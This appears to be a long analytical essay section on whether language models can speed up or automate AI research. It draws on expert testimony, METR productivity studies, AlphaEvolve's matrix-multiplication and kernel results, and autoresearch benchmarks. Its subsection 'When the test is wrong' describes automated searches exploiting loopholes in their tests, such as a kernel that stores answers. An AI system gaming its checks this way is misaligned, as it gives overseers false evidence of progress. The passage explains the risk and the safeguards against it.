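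In June 2024 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote that whenever he tried to explore something slightly unorthodox, models "always just rehash the commonly accepted beliefs" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Howard considered this worse than no help because it gave the false impression that there was nothing to explore. He did not name a model or a specific question, and he wrote this before companies released the first models that reason at length before answering.

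### Karpathy's two verdicts

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding agents had been "not net useful" for nanochat, which he had just released after a little more than a month's work. Nanochat is about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small chatbot.

Karpathy's code trained a neural network on eight chips at once. Each chip computes gradients from its own share of the data, and the chips then combine their results. PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, includes a component for this, but Karpathy had written his own routine inside the optimiser. The models kept trying to restore the standard component. They also added error handling he did not want and called outdated functions. He preferred to type the first few letters of a line and let a model complete it, which took less effort than describing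 the line in English.

Agents did help him with two parts of the project. One was a script that generates a report, which he called boilerplate. The other was a faster version of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into fragments, written in a programming language he barely knew. He had an older version that he fully understood, and tests to catch mistakes.

Patel suggested that models were therefore worst at the work that forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on. Karpathy agreed and said this was partly why his timelines were longer than other people's. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought artificial general intelligence was at least a decade away.

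By March 2026 Karpathy was giving different advice. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes how he spent months tuning a small training program by hand, then left an agent to work on it overnight. The agent found adjustments he had missed. He now told researchers to take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective metric exists, but added that models remained worse at anything "softer".

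Five months of progress in models probably explains some of this, but the two jobs were also very different. In October Karpathy wanted code that fitted his own unusual design, and only he could tell whether it did. In the later case the design already existed, and the agent could measure whether a change had improved it.

### Mathematicians and scientists

Aaron Pixton, who works on algebraic geometry at the University of Michigan, estimated in August 2026 that language models speed up his research by no more than about 15 per cent (Pixton, 2026, *Large Language Models in Math*).

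He often uses coding agents to compute examples that are too messy to do by hand, and language models to find papers by meaning when he doesn't know the right keywords. But these tasks never took much of his time. Working 15 per cent faster reduces the time needed by 13 per cent, because 1/1.15 is about 0.87. If coding and searching filled only 13 per cent of his week, a model that did both instantly could save no more than that. He writes that the main bottleneck is his own understanding, which grows with the hours he spends thinking or talking to other mathematicians.

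Models are less help with understanding. Pixton finds them poor at explaining papers because their summaries tend to omit critical hypotheses. They are good at checking whether he has missed something simple, such as an easy counterexample, but they rarely succeed on problems he expects to be hard. Recently he asked a model to prove a statement by a method he suggested, and it returned a four-step proof. The first step contained a small observation that was new to him, but the other three relied on plausible lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to repair them, then gave up and found a better argument himself.

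Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, has been more enthusiastic in public, but he describes his own work similarly. According to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), he compared an earlier model to a mediocre graduate student in September 2024 and now regularly uses ChatGPT for images and code. In March 2026 he told Patel that his current papers would take five times as long to write without AI. They contain more plots, more numerical checks and deeper literature searches than before. AI would not save him much time on a paper like those he wrote in 2020, without these additions. He still solves the hardest part with pen and paper. When the standard techniques fail, models can suggest others, but he finds that pursuing them often wastes more time than it saves.

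Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, describes in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) how he gave the model open questions from a paper on the sizes of sums of sets of integers. In under two hours it produced a result that he judged to be at the level of a reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD. He contributed no mathematical ideas and says he did nothing clever with the prompts. The result relied heavily on work by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, who checked it and considered its main new idea original and clever. From his wider experience with models, Gowers reported useful contributions but no "game-changing ideas" so far.

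Some theoretical researchers find language models useful but limited. In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, who studies quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin, described using GPT-5 on a proof about quantum complexity classes. The model's first answer was wrong. Aaronson explained how he knew, and after a few more rounds it gave him something useful (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought a model could help an expert get unstuck but almost certainly could not write the whole paper. In a comment on Aaronson's post, *The QMA Singularity*, Joshua Zelinsky reported a similar experience with a much smaller problem. He had extended a lemma about ordinary integers to the Gaussian integers, which include the square root of −1, and then gave GPT-5 the same task with a little guidance.

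The most favourable accounts tend to come from people whose ideas are easy to try on a computer. In *On Using LLMs in Research* (April 2026), the computational scientist antble writes that when code takes little effort to write, researchers can test more hypotheses and abandon weak ones sooner. Mathematicians can be just as impressed. Daniel Litt, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), wrote that the technology is very likely "bigger than the computer" after a February challenge in which models, some with human help, solved more than half of ten research-level questions.

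### What AI researchers expected

Most of these people do not build language models. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews on this question with people who study or build AI. The researchers invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

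Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which models become very good at coding, then take over parts of research, and eventually run whole research projects. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, although sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many of these expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants thought validation was the harder problem. Models can already produce ideas in bulk, but someone has to tell the good ones from the bad.

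Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. There were exceptions. One professor imagined a vast automated search over training choices and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can identify such an idea in advance, but still expected AI to improve its successors without one, by finding much more efficient ways to pre-train models within a year or two.

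The participants offered several explanations for the divide. Lab staff had watched models overcome one predicted limit after another. They had often joined because they already believed in rapid progress, and their employers benefit when investors believe in it too. Academics worked in a culture that rewards criticism, and some feared that talk of an intelligence explosion would make them look like cranks. Both groups had relevant experience, but each also had a reason to favor its own view.

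Field and colleagues do not claim that their sample is representative. They found ten participants through referrals and professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme in AI safety research, and seven through publications on closely related topics. These participants have probably thought harder about the question than most AI researchers, but they may also take the possibility more seriously. The interviews took place before both of Karpathy's verdicts.

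### Why models might help least at the edge

Karpathy attributed this to a lack of examples, because models are good at code that is common on the internet and nanochat was unlike most of it. Tao made a related point about mathematics in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (Simons Foundation, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI draws its success from "very mature theories and textbooks".

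A model can still do well on a problem it has not read about if the necessary methods are in print. By March, models had helped to solve about fifty of the open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Tao says that almost all of these had practically no literature. The typical solution combined an obscure technique with a known result from elsewhere. A model has less to draw on when the methods do not exist yet, which is what many researchers mean by the edge of their field.

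Much of what experts know is also never published. Papers rarely include failed approaches, and code rarely explains every decision behind it. Tao described how two mathematicians try a strategy, see where it fails, adjust it and gradually learn which approaches might work. He said models tend to succeed or fail outright and are bad at identifying useful intermediate stages. When he starts a new session, the model retains nothing from the last one, while a human collaborator would remember what failed.

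An expert could write all this down for the model, but that takes time. Pixton's questions often arise deep inside a longer line of thought, with their own definitions and conventions, and he has to explain these before the question makes sense to anyone else. He may then wait up to three hours for an answer. He still finds the effort worthwhile, because writing out the question often clears up his confusion before he sends it. But most questions in a working day are small, and for those the effort can easily outweigh the benefit.

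Howard and Karpathy both complained that models tend towards the usual answer, and simple probability could explain why. Suppose 99 of every 100 training programs use PyTorch's standard component, and the details of Karpathy's code are twenty times as likely in a program that doesn't use it. The odds that his program is an exception are then 20 to 99, which is a probability of about 17 per cent. A model that had learned these frequencies perfectly would still give the standard component a probability of about 83 per cent.

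Better evidence should overcome this pull. If Karpathy's instructions raised the odds of an exception a thousandfold, its probability would rise to 91 per cent. But he complained that the models kept returning to the standard component, so they seem to have given his instructions too little weight. The same tendency could affect a literature search without anyone noticing. The computational scientist warns in the notes that models stay close to the mainstream of a topic and are less reliable at finding neglected ideas and strange exceptions.

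Some of these obstacles look easier to remove than others. An agent that reads a whole codebase needs less explanation, and further training can make models follow unusual instructions more faithfully. Getting a model to learn from weeks of failed attempts is harder, because the model must keep the right lessons and discard the rest.

### From "it does not help me" to "it cannot bootstrap"

An expert who finds models unhelpful has learned how particular models perform on a particular kind of work. To conclude that models cannot bootstrap, the expert would also have to show that later models will share that weakness and that AI research depends on the same kind of work.

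The accounts give reasons to doubt that the weakness is permanent. Howard's is more than two years old. Pixton, who wrote a similar assessment in August 2025, thinks some conversations with models began to improve his mathematical understanding in 2026, though only slightly. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* describes one researcher's attempts to get several generations of models to reproduce his old paper on evolving three-dimensional shapes. The early attempts needed paragraphs of instructions and mostly failed. Recent models need little more than a link to the paper, although they still make coding mistakes and judge the resulting images badly. He has yet to see one propose a simple, neat idea like the one in the paper, but he suspects that this may not matter much for automated research.

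Poor prompting explains some failures, too. If Aaronson had stopped after GPT-5's first answer, he would have had only a confident mistake to report. But prompting doesn't explain all the differences in results, since Gowers succeeded with ordinary requests and Pixton failed after spending several days trying to get models to repair a proof. Pixton was using frontier models in August 2026, so his account is particularly hard to dismiss as out of date.

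The public record also overrepresents successes. Tao told Patel that systematic studies of open problems find a success rate of perhaps 1 or 2 per cent on any given problem, while social media posts are mostly about the successes. Companies have an incentive to publicize their successes too. By August 2026, OpenAI had published solutions, each costing less than $2,000, to ten problems on which it said there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them.

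When a model has a low success rate, a mathematician and a company can report very different results from it, and both can be accurate. Suppose the model can solve one open problem in a hundred. A mathematician who tries it on her three favourite problems has a 97 per cent chance of seeing it fail on all of them, while a company that runs it on a thousand problems can expect to announce about ten solutions.

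Running a model many times on the same problem helps only if the model has some chance of solving it. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 300 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of producing a solution (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But if the model can solve only one problem in a hundred, 300 attempts at any of the others will achieve nothing. Tao's evidence fits the second case better. After the first wave of Erdős solutions, he knew of three separate efforts to run frontier models on every problem in the collection, and by March none had produced another solution without human help. He compared the models to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person, but cannot hold on to a ledge and jump again from there. He expected a few more problems to be solved when the models next improved.

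In AI research, models can sometimes build on partial progress, which Tao found them unable to do in mathematics. In the loop that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent could build on any edit that lowered the loss, however slightly, so small gains could accumulate. But the loss cannot guide the agent to a distant idea whose first version makes things worse.

If a model's answers are right 1 per cent of the time, an expert who needs a day to check each one will spend, on average, a hundred days for every correct answer. Pixton often doesn't try to verify a long proof from a model. Tao has warned that AI can produce polished arguments that hide the weak step, according to OpenAI (2026). Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026) reports that dozens of AI proofs that nobody has vouched for have accumulated on the website that collects Erdős's problems.

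Proof checkers such as Lean can remove this burden, but only for part of mathematics. According to Nature, people can so far write only a limited range of mathematics in Lean, and extending that range is slow. Many of Pixton's questions would be hard to handle in Lean for another reason. He may want a good formula for some quantity, or a "nice description" of a mathematical object, and no program can check whether a description is nice. Gowers similarly warned that his experience in combinatorics, where people usually start with a definite question, might not carry over to fields where they start with a set of ideas and explore them.

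Pixton's 15 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how much models can improve the efficiency of a training program, which is much easier to measure. It may be a better guide to the parts of AI research that resemble his work, such as deciding what to study or understanding why a method works. Karpathy's earlier experience should count for more than a mathematician's, because he was writing code to train language models. But much of his difficulty was in getting the models to follow his style and assumptions, and an automated laboratory would not need code written to his taste.

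### Impressions and measurements

People can also be wrong about whether a tool helped them. METR tested this with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, so their estimate was off by about 40 percentage points.

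The developers were skilled and knew their code well, much like Karpathy with nanochat. The result supports his complaint, but it also undermines self-reports as a method, because METR would have reported a speed-up if it had only interviewed the developers.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones, but both confidence intervals extended to a slowdown of 9 per cent. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found that AI saved about 6 per cent of the time overall, and 12 per cent on tasks that the developers had expected it to speed up substantially.

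By then, the experiment was becoming less reliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Since the missing people and tasks were probably those that AI would have helped most, METR considered its estimates of the speedup too low. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than a year earlier, but could not say by how much.

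METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much AI multiplied the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times across three versions of the question. Tao's papers show how gains in speed can exceed gains in value. He can produce a plot in minutes that would once have taken hours, but he would not have made the plot before, and the hardest part of the paper takes as long as ever.

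Even the lower figures may be inflated. METR looked closely at seven people who had each given at least two estimates of tenfold or more. It could inspect the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to be realistic, as METR was inclined to think, or they may have overcorrected.

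People also underrate AI, though nobody has measured this mistake as carefully. Karpathy had spent months on his training program when the agent found improvements he had overlooked, and The Decoder reports his view that researchers at the major laboratories trust their own intuition too much. An expert may easily notice an hour lost to a bad suggestion but never learn of a good one that a model would have found overnight. The direct evidence shows people overrating AI, so a sceptic can fairly discount glowing reports from programmers, but that evidence is no reason to treat disappointed reports as accurate.

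### What the testimony establishes

The accounts are most reliable about where models fail, because people with very different attitudes to AI report the same pattern. Tao is optimistic about AI in mathematics and Pixton is more reserved, but both still do the hardest part of their work themselves. Even Gowers, who reports the most impressive result, had seen no game-changing ideas from a model by May 2026. This is good evidence that, well into 2026, models often failed to supply what experts most wanted, even when the experts used current ones with some patience.

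The difficulties were greatest when workers could not state the goal in advance or had to judge each answer themselves, and smallest when known methods could be combined or a program could measure success. AI research includes both kinds of work. If the second kind is enough to produce more capable models, experts' disappointment with the first kind will not stop that progress. Workers cannot tell from their own use how far models can get with the second kind, because they try only a few suggestions a day, while an automated search can try thousands.

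## Finding algorithms by search against an automatic test

In generate-and-test search, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. Because the scoring is automatic, the search can try thousands of suggestions without an expert spending a day on each. This method has produced previously unknown algorithms, and Google has used some of them to train its own models faster. It still depends on people to choose the problem and write the test.

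### How the search works

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the procedure:

1. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function, which runs a candidate and returns one or more scores.
2. The system picks a "parent" from its database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
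3. A language model writes an edit to the parent.
4. The system applies the edit, runs the evaluation function and stores the new program with its scores.
5. The cycle repeats, with many copies running at once.

The starting program can be very crude, as long as it runs. To save computation, the system can give each candidate an easy test first and run the more demanding tests only on those that pass.

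The search works because small improvements accumulate. Suppose an algorithm needs fifteen separate changes, each of which raises the score, and one proposal in 200 is the right next change. A search that keeps each improvement needs about 3,000 proposals (15 × 200), whereas one that had to make all fifteen changes at once would need 200¹⁵, too many to try.

This arithmetic assumes that every step raises the score, but a simple loop like the one Zhao and colleagues studied gets stuck when the next step would first lower it. AlphaEvolve reduces this problem by keeping a varied population of programs. It combines two older techniques, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) also describes. One divides the programs into "islands" that evolve separately, and the other balances scores against variety in features such as length or complexity. A mediocre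 but unusual program can therefore survive long enough for a later edit to improve it.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which DeepMind published in 2023. FunSearch could change only one Python function, of up to 10 or 20 lines, and it needed a test that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor. It also needed millions of proposals. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) cites a run that used two million programs and cost $800 to $1,400 in computing to find one mathematical object.

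AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines, run tests that take hours, and get results from thousands of proposals. Novikov and colleagues used two models together, a fast one to generate many proposals and a more capable one to make occasional better ones. When they replaced both with a single small model, the results got worse. FunSearch, by contrast, had gained nothing from larger models. This difference matters for bootstrapping because better language models now also improve the search for algorithms.

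Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. Most involved finding an object that maximises or minimises some quantity. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of the problems and beat it on about 20 per cent. Many of the gains were tiny. On a problem Erdős posed about overlapping sets, it lowered the bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In eleven dimensions, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touched a central sphere; the previous record was 592.

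Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, compares AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres in eleven dimensions with two papers by mathematicians that had reached 592. One of those papers set records in several dimensions through a general study of symmetry, and covered the eleven-dimensional case in a single paragraph. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who stresses that he is not a mathematician, suspects that this study will prove more fruitful than an isolated arrangement of spheres. He also complains that DeepMind did not publish the problems on which AlphaEvolve failed to set a record, or how much human time each success took.

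Other groups soon built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems, and it got good results with models that anyone can download. So the method does not depend on Google's models, although it is easier to match a record once somebody has shown which problems this kind of search works on.

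By 2026 some systems also automated part of the preparation. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a published AI paper. Its agents find the code and data, identify the score the paper's method was meant to improve, reproduce that score, and then search for changes that beat it. Li, Shao and colleagues report improving on the methods of 105 papers, by nearly 10 per cent on average and in about five hours per paper. The system took its targets from the papers, so people had still chosen the benchmarks.

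### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns matrix multiplication, which makes up much of the computation in a neural network. The schoolbook method for two 2-by-2 matrices uses eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven but needs more additions. One of his seven products is (*a*₁₁ + *a*₂₂)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₂₂).

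The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because the entries can themselves be matrices. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so Strassen's method needs seven products of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers. That makes 49 multiplications instead of the 64 that the schoolbook method needs. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

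The same recursion works for larger matrices. Since 4096 is 4⁶, a 4096-by-4096 product takes six levels of 4-by-4 steps:

| Method | Multiplications, 4-by-4 | Multiplications, 4096-by-4096 |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | 64⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion |
| Strassen, applied repeatedly | 49 | 49⁶ ≈ 13.8 billion |
| AlphaEvolve, applied repeatedly | 48 | 48⁶ ≈ 12.2 billion |

AlphaEvolve's method uses about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's at this size. Each level saves only 2 per cent, so halving the number of multiplications would take 34 levels and a matrix with about 3 × 10²⁰ rows.

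The language models improved a search program, which then found the 48 products. Finding such a method means splitting a particular three-dimensional grid of numbers into 48 simple pieces that add up to it exactly. Researchers often look for the pieces by gradient descent, the technique that also trains neural networks. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard program of this type, and the models made fifteen successive edits to it. They added random noise to help the program escape dead ends, a penalty for very large values, and a term in the loss that pushed the numbers towards whole or half values.

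Each of these edits resembles something machine-learning engineers already do. As with the transformer, the novelty was in the combination. But Uszkoreit bet on self-attention before experiments had shown that it would work, whereas this search generated thousands of proposals and used their test results to choose which to keep.

### What was already known, and what people added

People had known for decades how to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications, provided that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a trick based on the identity

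*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ = (*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) − *a*₁*a*₂ − *b*₁*b*₂.

The right-hand side has three products instead of two, but *a*₁*a*₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and *b*₁*b*₂ only on a column of the second, so each can be computed once and reused for a whole row or column of the answer. A 4-by-4 product then takes 32 products that mix entries from both matrices, plus 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns, for a total of 48. The identity fails if *a*₂*b*₂ differs from *b*₂*a*₂, as it normally does when the entries are matrices. Winograd's trick therefore cannot be applied recursively, and its saving does not compound. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such methods exist.

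Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the first to find a 48-multiplication method that works recursively for complex matrices. However, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, note an earlier announcement of a similar result. They cite later work which found that the earlier method is different and cannot avoid complex numbers.

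One of Davis's main objections was that AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers. Multiplying two of them takes three ordinary multiplications, so the method might need as many as 144 for matrices of ordinary numbers. Dumas and colleagues removed this objection within weeks. Transforming the three matrices that define a method in ways that cancel out gives a new method with the same number of multiplications, and they found a transformation that left only ordinary fractions. They also had to work out for themselves that the 48 products in AlphaEvolve's answer fall into two families, of 16 and 32, and that symmetries generate each family from a single product.

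The new method still needed many additions. A naive version used 1,216 operations besides the 48 multiplications, and Dumas and colleagues cut these to 315 with their own software. Their follow-up paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), deals with rounding errors.

Even 315 is a lot. If the recursion continues down to single entries, this version takes about 10.84*n*^2.7925 operations to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, against about 7*n*^2.8074 for Strassen's original, so it takes fewer only when *n* exceeds about six trillion. Dumas and colleagues also give a variant that reduces 10.84 to 7 by changing how the matrices are represented, but the same change speeds up Strassen's method too.

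### Is the 48-multiplication method a breakthrough?

AlphaEvolve's method was new, or nearly so, and other researchers have built on it. But it doesn't change which problems anyone can solve, so it is not a qualitative breakthrough in the sense defined earlier. Davis points out that theorists already had methods whose number of operations grows only as about *n*^2.37, although those are hopelessly impractical. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't beat that theoretical record, and so far it hasn't improved everyday practice either.

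The result is still impressive because specialists had wanted to beat 49 multiplications for more than half a century and had built automated searches to do it. DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a specialised system trained by reinforcement learning, reached 47 in 2022, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022) introduced a random walk that uses no language model. Each step turns one correct method into another and occasionally removes a multiplication. *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (2023) improved the walk, still without a language model, and found better methods for 5-by-5 matrices using only a single processor thread.

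A flip graph works on matrix multiplication because people figured out which steps preserve correctness. AlphaEvolve's language models can suggest sensible edits to almost any program, so nobody has to design the steps for each new problem. DeepMind's Matej Balog told VentureBeat, in *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, that the team was surprised that a more general system beat AlphaTensor. AlphaEvolve's search method, which people invented, is a better candidate for a breakthrough than anything it has found, because it lets researchers treat many design problems as searches over programs.

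### Gains that fed back into AI development

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure. Training a Gemini model involves large matrix multiplications, which a kernel divides into tiles that fit the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing the tile sizes. The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average with this rule than with the one Google's experts had designed, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Novikov and colleagues say that this took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering.

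AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources on average. It made a FlashAttention kernel 32 per cent faster for a model that Google runs at large scale. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for Google's AI chips, though other design tools independently found the same improvement.

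With these gains, Gemini models improved the process that trains Gemini models. But halving training time would take about 70 successive savings of 1 per cent, and they could not all come from the same kernel. If making it 23 per cent faster cut total time by 1 per cent, the kernel accounted for only about 5 per cent of the total, which is the most that speeding it up could save.

Anthropic has reported much larger gains on a test of its own. It gives its models code that trains a small language model and asks them to make the code run faster. The company says its models sped the code up about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026.

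The 52-fold figure shows how quickly models have improved at this kind of programming, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic's real training runs became 52 times faster. The possible speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was. Experts had already worked on Google's kernel, which left less to improve.

The chip's maximum speed also limits the possible speed-up, as it does for kernels. Code that starts at 1 per cent of that speed reaches 52 per cent after a 52-fold speed-up, so it can't become even twice as fast again. To go further, someone has to change the computation itself, as Strassen did when he removed a multiplication, or find a way of learning that needs less computation. Agents have also begun to search for better training methods, but testing those is slower and noisier than timing code.

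### Does search replace insight?

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge, such as principles of good chess, into their systems. This helps for a while, but then a more general method, which relies on search or learning and can use more computation, overtakes it. Sutton's examples included chess, Go and computer vision.

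Some people now apply the lesson to AI research itself. They argue that a researcher's intuition about which algorithm to try is also human knowledge, so a large enough search should eventually beat it. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge says there is "no reason why AI research should be granted an exemption" and predicts that models will improve themselves without human involvement.

Smith's experiment gives this view some support. He built an agent that had to work like a scientist, writing down a hypothesis and a numerical prediction before each test and comparing them with the result afterwards. When it got stuck, a second agent suggested a radically different way to see the problem. The system's program for finding recurring patterns in DNA scored 0.842, against 0.803 for a standard tool (1 is perfect), and ran eleven times as fast.

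Smith then tested whether the scientific procedure had helped, under a plan he had registered in advance. He compared ten versions of the loop with the best of a set of independent draws from the same model. Seven of the ten did not beat the best draw. The full procedure did worse than the best draw and used seven to eight times as much text. A minimal loop, which gave the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt, did best. The score therefore did not depend on the agent's hypotheses, though they may have looked like insight.

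This is one researcher's work on a problem with more than thirty years of published methods, where a model's first draft may already be close to the best it can do. Novikov and colleagues found that results on matrix multiplication got worse when the models always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes. Together, the experiments suggest that building on earlier improvements can matter a great deal on some problems, and that explicit reasoning about why an edit should work sometimes adds little.

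The usual reply to Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" is that people did the important work before the search began. They chose the problem, decided how to represent a solution and wrote the test. They also invented the general methods he praised, including neural networks and the algorithms that train them.

Most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical discoveries concerned problems that Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao had suggested, and both advised on how to formulate them. People also chose the representation. Novikov and colleagues say their key innovation in this work was to evolve programs that search for an object, rather than the object itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would steer it towards valid solutions.

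However, people may not need to repeat this work for every discovery. A laboratory can reuse a reliable timer or a good measure of loss for any number of searches. AutoSOTA already extracts targets from published papers without being told what they are. A search might also find the next general method, even though people invented the earlier ones. For example, an automatic test on small networks could have picked out the transformer if a model had proposed it.

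The more serious obstacle is the amount of computation that testing takes. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computation to test each candidate, or 300,000 hours for 3,000 candidates. No laboratory can afford thousands of full-sized training runs, so it has to rely on small-scale tests, and someone has to judge when their results will hold at full size.

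### When the test is wrong

A search will exploit a flaw in its test as readily as a good idea. If a mathematician wants a function that never falls below zero but her test checks only a thousand points, the search may well return one that dips below zero between them. If a kernel's test always uses the same inputs, a program that stores the answers will look extraordinarily fast.

A large search is more likely to exploit loopholes in its test. If one proposal in ten thousand exploits a loophole, a search of two million programs, the size of FunSearch's, will produce about 200 of them. These will often score higher than legitimate solutions, so the system will use them as parents for new programs and refine the exploit.

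Novikov and colleagues guarded against such errors. A set of 48 pieces must add up to exactly the right grid to work as an exact method, so their test rounded every number to the nearest whole or half before checking. For the tile sizes, they checked the result on half of the input shapes, which they had kept out of the search. For FlashAttention, they compared outputs on random inputs during the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for every input. In mathematics, Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says that any such discovery needs a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who can certify it.

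Even a test with no loopholes can mislead, because many measurements are noisy. Suppose a training program's score varies by about 0.5 per cent from run to run, and a search tries a thousand edits that have no effect. The best-scoring edit will appear to gain about 1.6 per cent, which is more than AlphaEvolve saved on Gemini's training time. Running that edit again on fresh data exposes the mistake, but this takes more computation, and a search that keeps reusing the same data for this check will start to fit that data too.

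Li and colleagues gave one of AutoSOTA's eight agents the job of blocking invalid gains, such as those from leaked test data or from breaking the original paper's evaluation rules. This is a sensible precaution, but the agent can only enforce rules that somebody thought to write, or notice violations that a language model can recognise. Some of a 10 per cent improvement could also be luck, unless the final score comes from data not used in the search. The test score alone cannot show whether the search has found a better algorithm or a flaw in the test, so someone still has to investigate results that look too good.

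## Whether research agents invent training methods or tune existing ones

A research agent that may edit a whole training program can adjust the learning rate or replace the learning rule, and you can't tell from its score which it did. Researchers have therefore compared agents with programs that can only tune settings, and have read the code agents leave behind. Most of what they found was tuning. Agents also made some real changes to how models learn, but the best-documented of these apply techniques people had already published.

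### Autoresearch and the classical optimisers

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, the agent loop he had left to work overnight. Each trial trains a language model of about 50 million weights for five minutes on one chip. The score is the loss on unseen text in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte. Karpathy's agent reached about 0.978 in fewer than a hundred trials. Other groups measured 0.991 to 0.993 for his starting program on their own chips, so the improvement was between 1 and 2 per cent.

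An improvement of that size could come from new ideas or from better settings. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared the agent with classical optimisers, which are statistical programs that choose settings without using any knowledge of neural networks. They took 14 hyperparameters (settings chosen before training begins) from Karpathy's program, including network depth, batch size and several learning rates. They gave each method 24 hours of training time and ran it three times.

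One of the classical optimisers, CMA-ES, draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the settings that scored well. Another, TPE, keeps separate statistical models of good and bad settings and tries new ones that resemble the good. The average results were:

| Method | Bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | about 0.991 |
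| Agent that chooses only the 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 |
| Random settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent that edits the code (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.9826 |
| Agent that edits the code (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| Agent that edits the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
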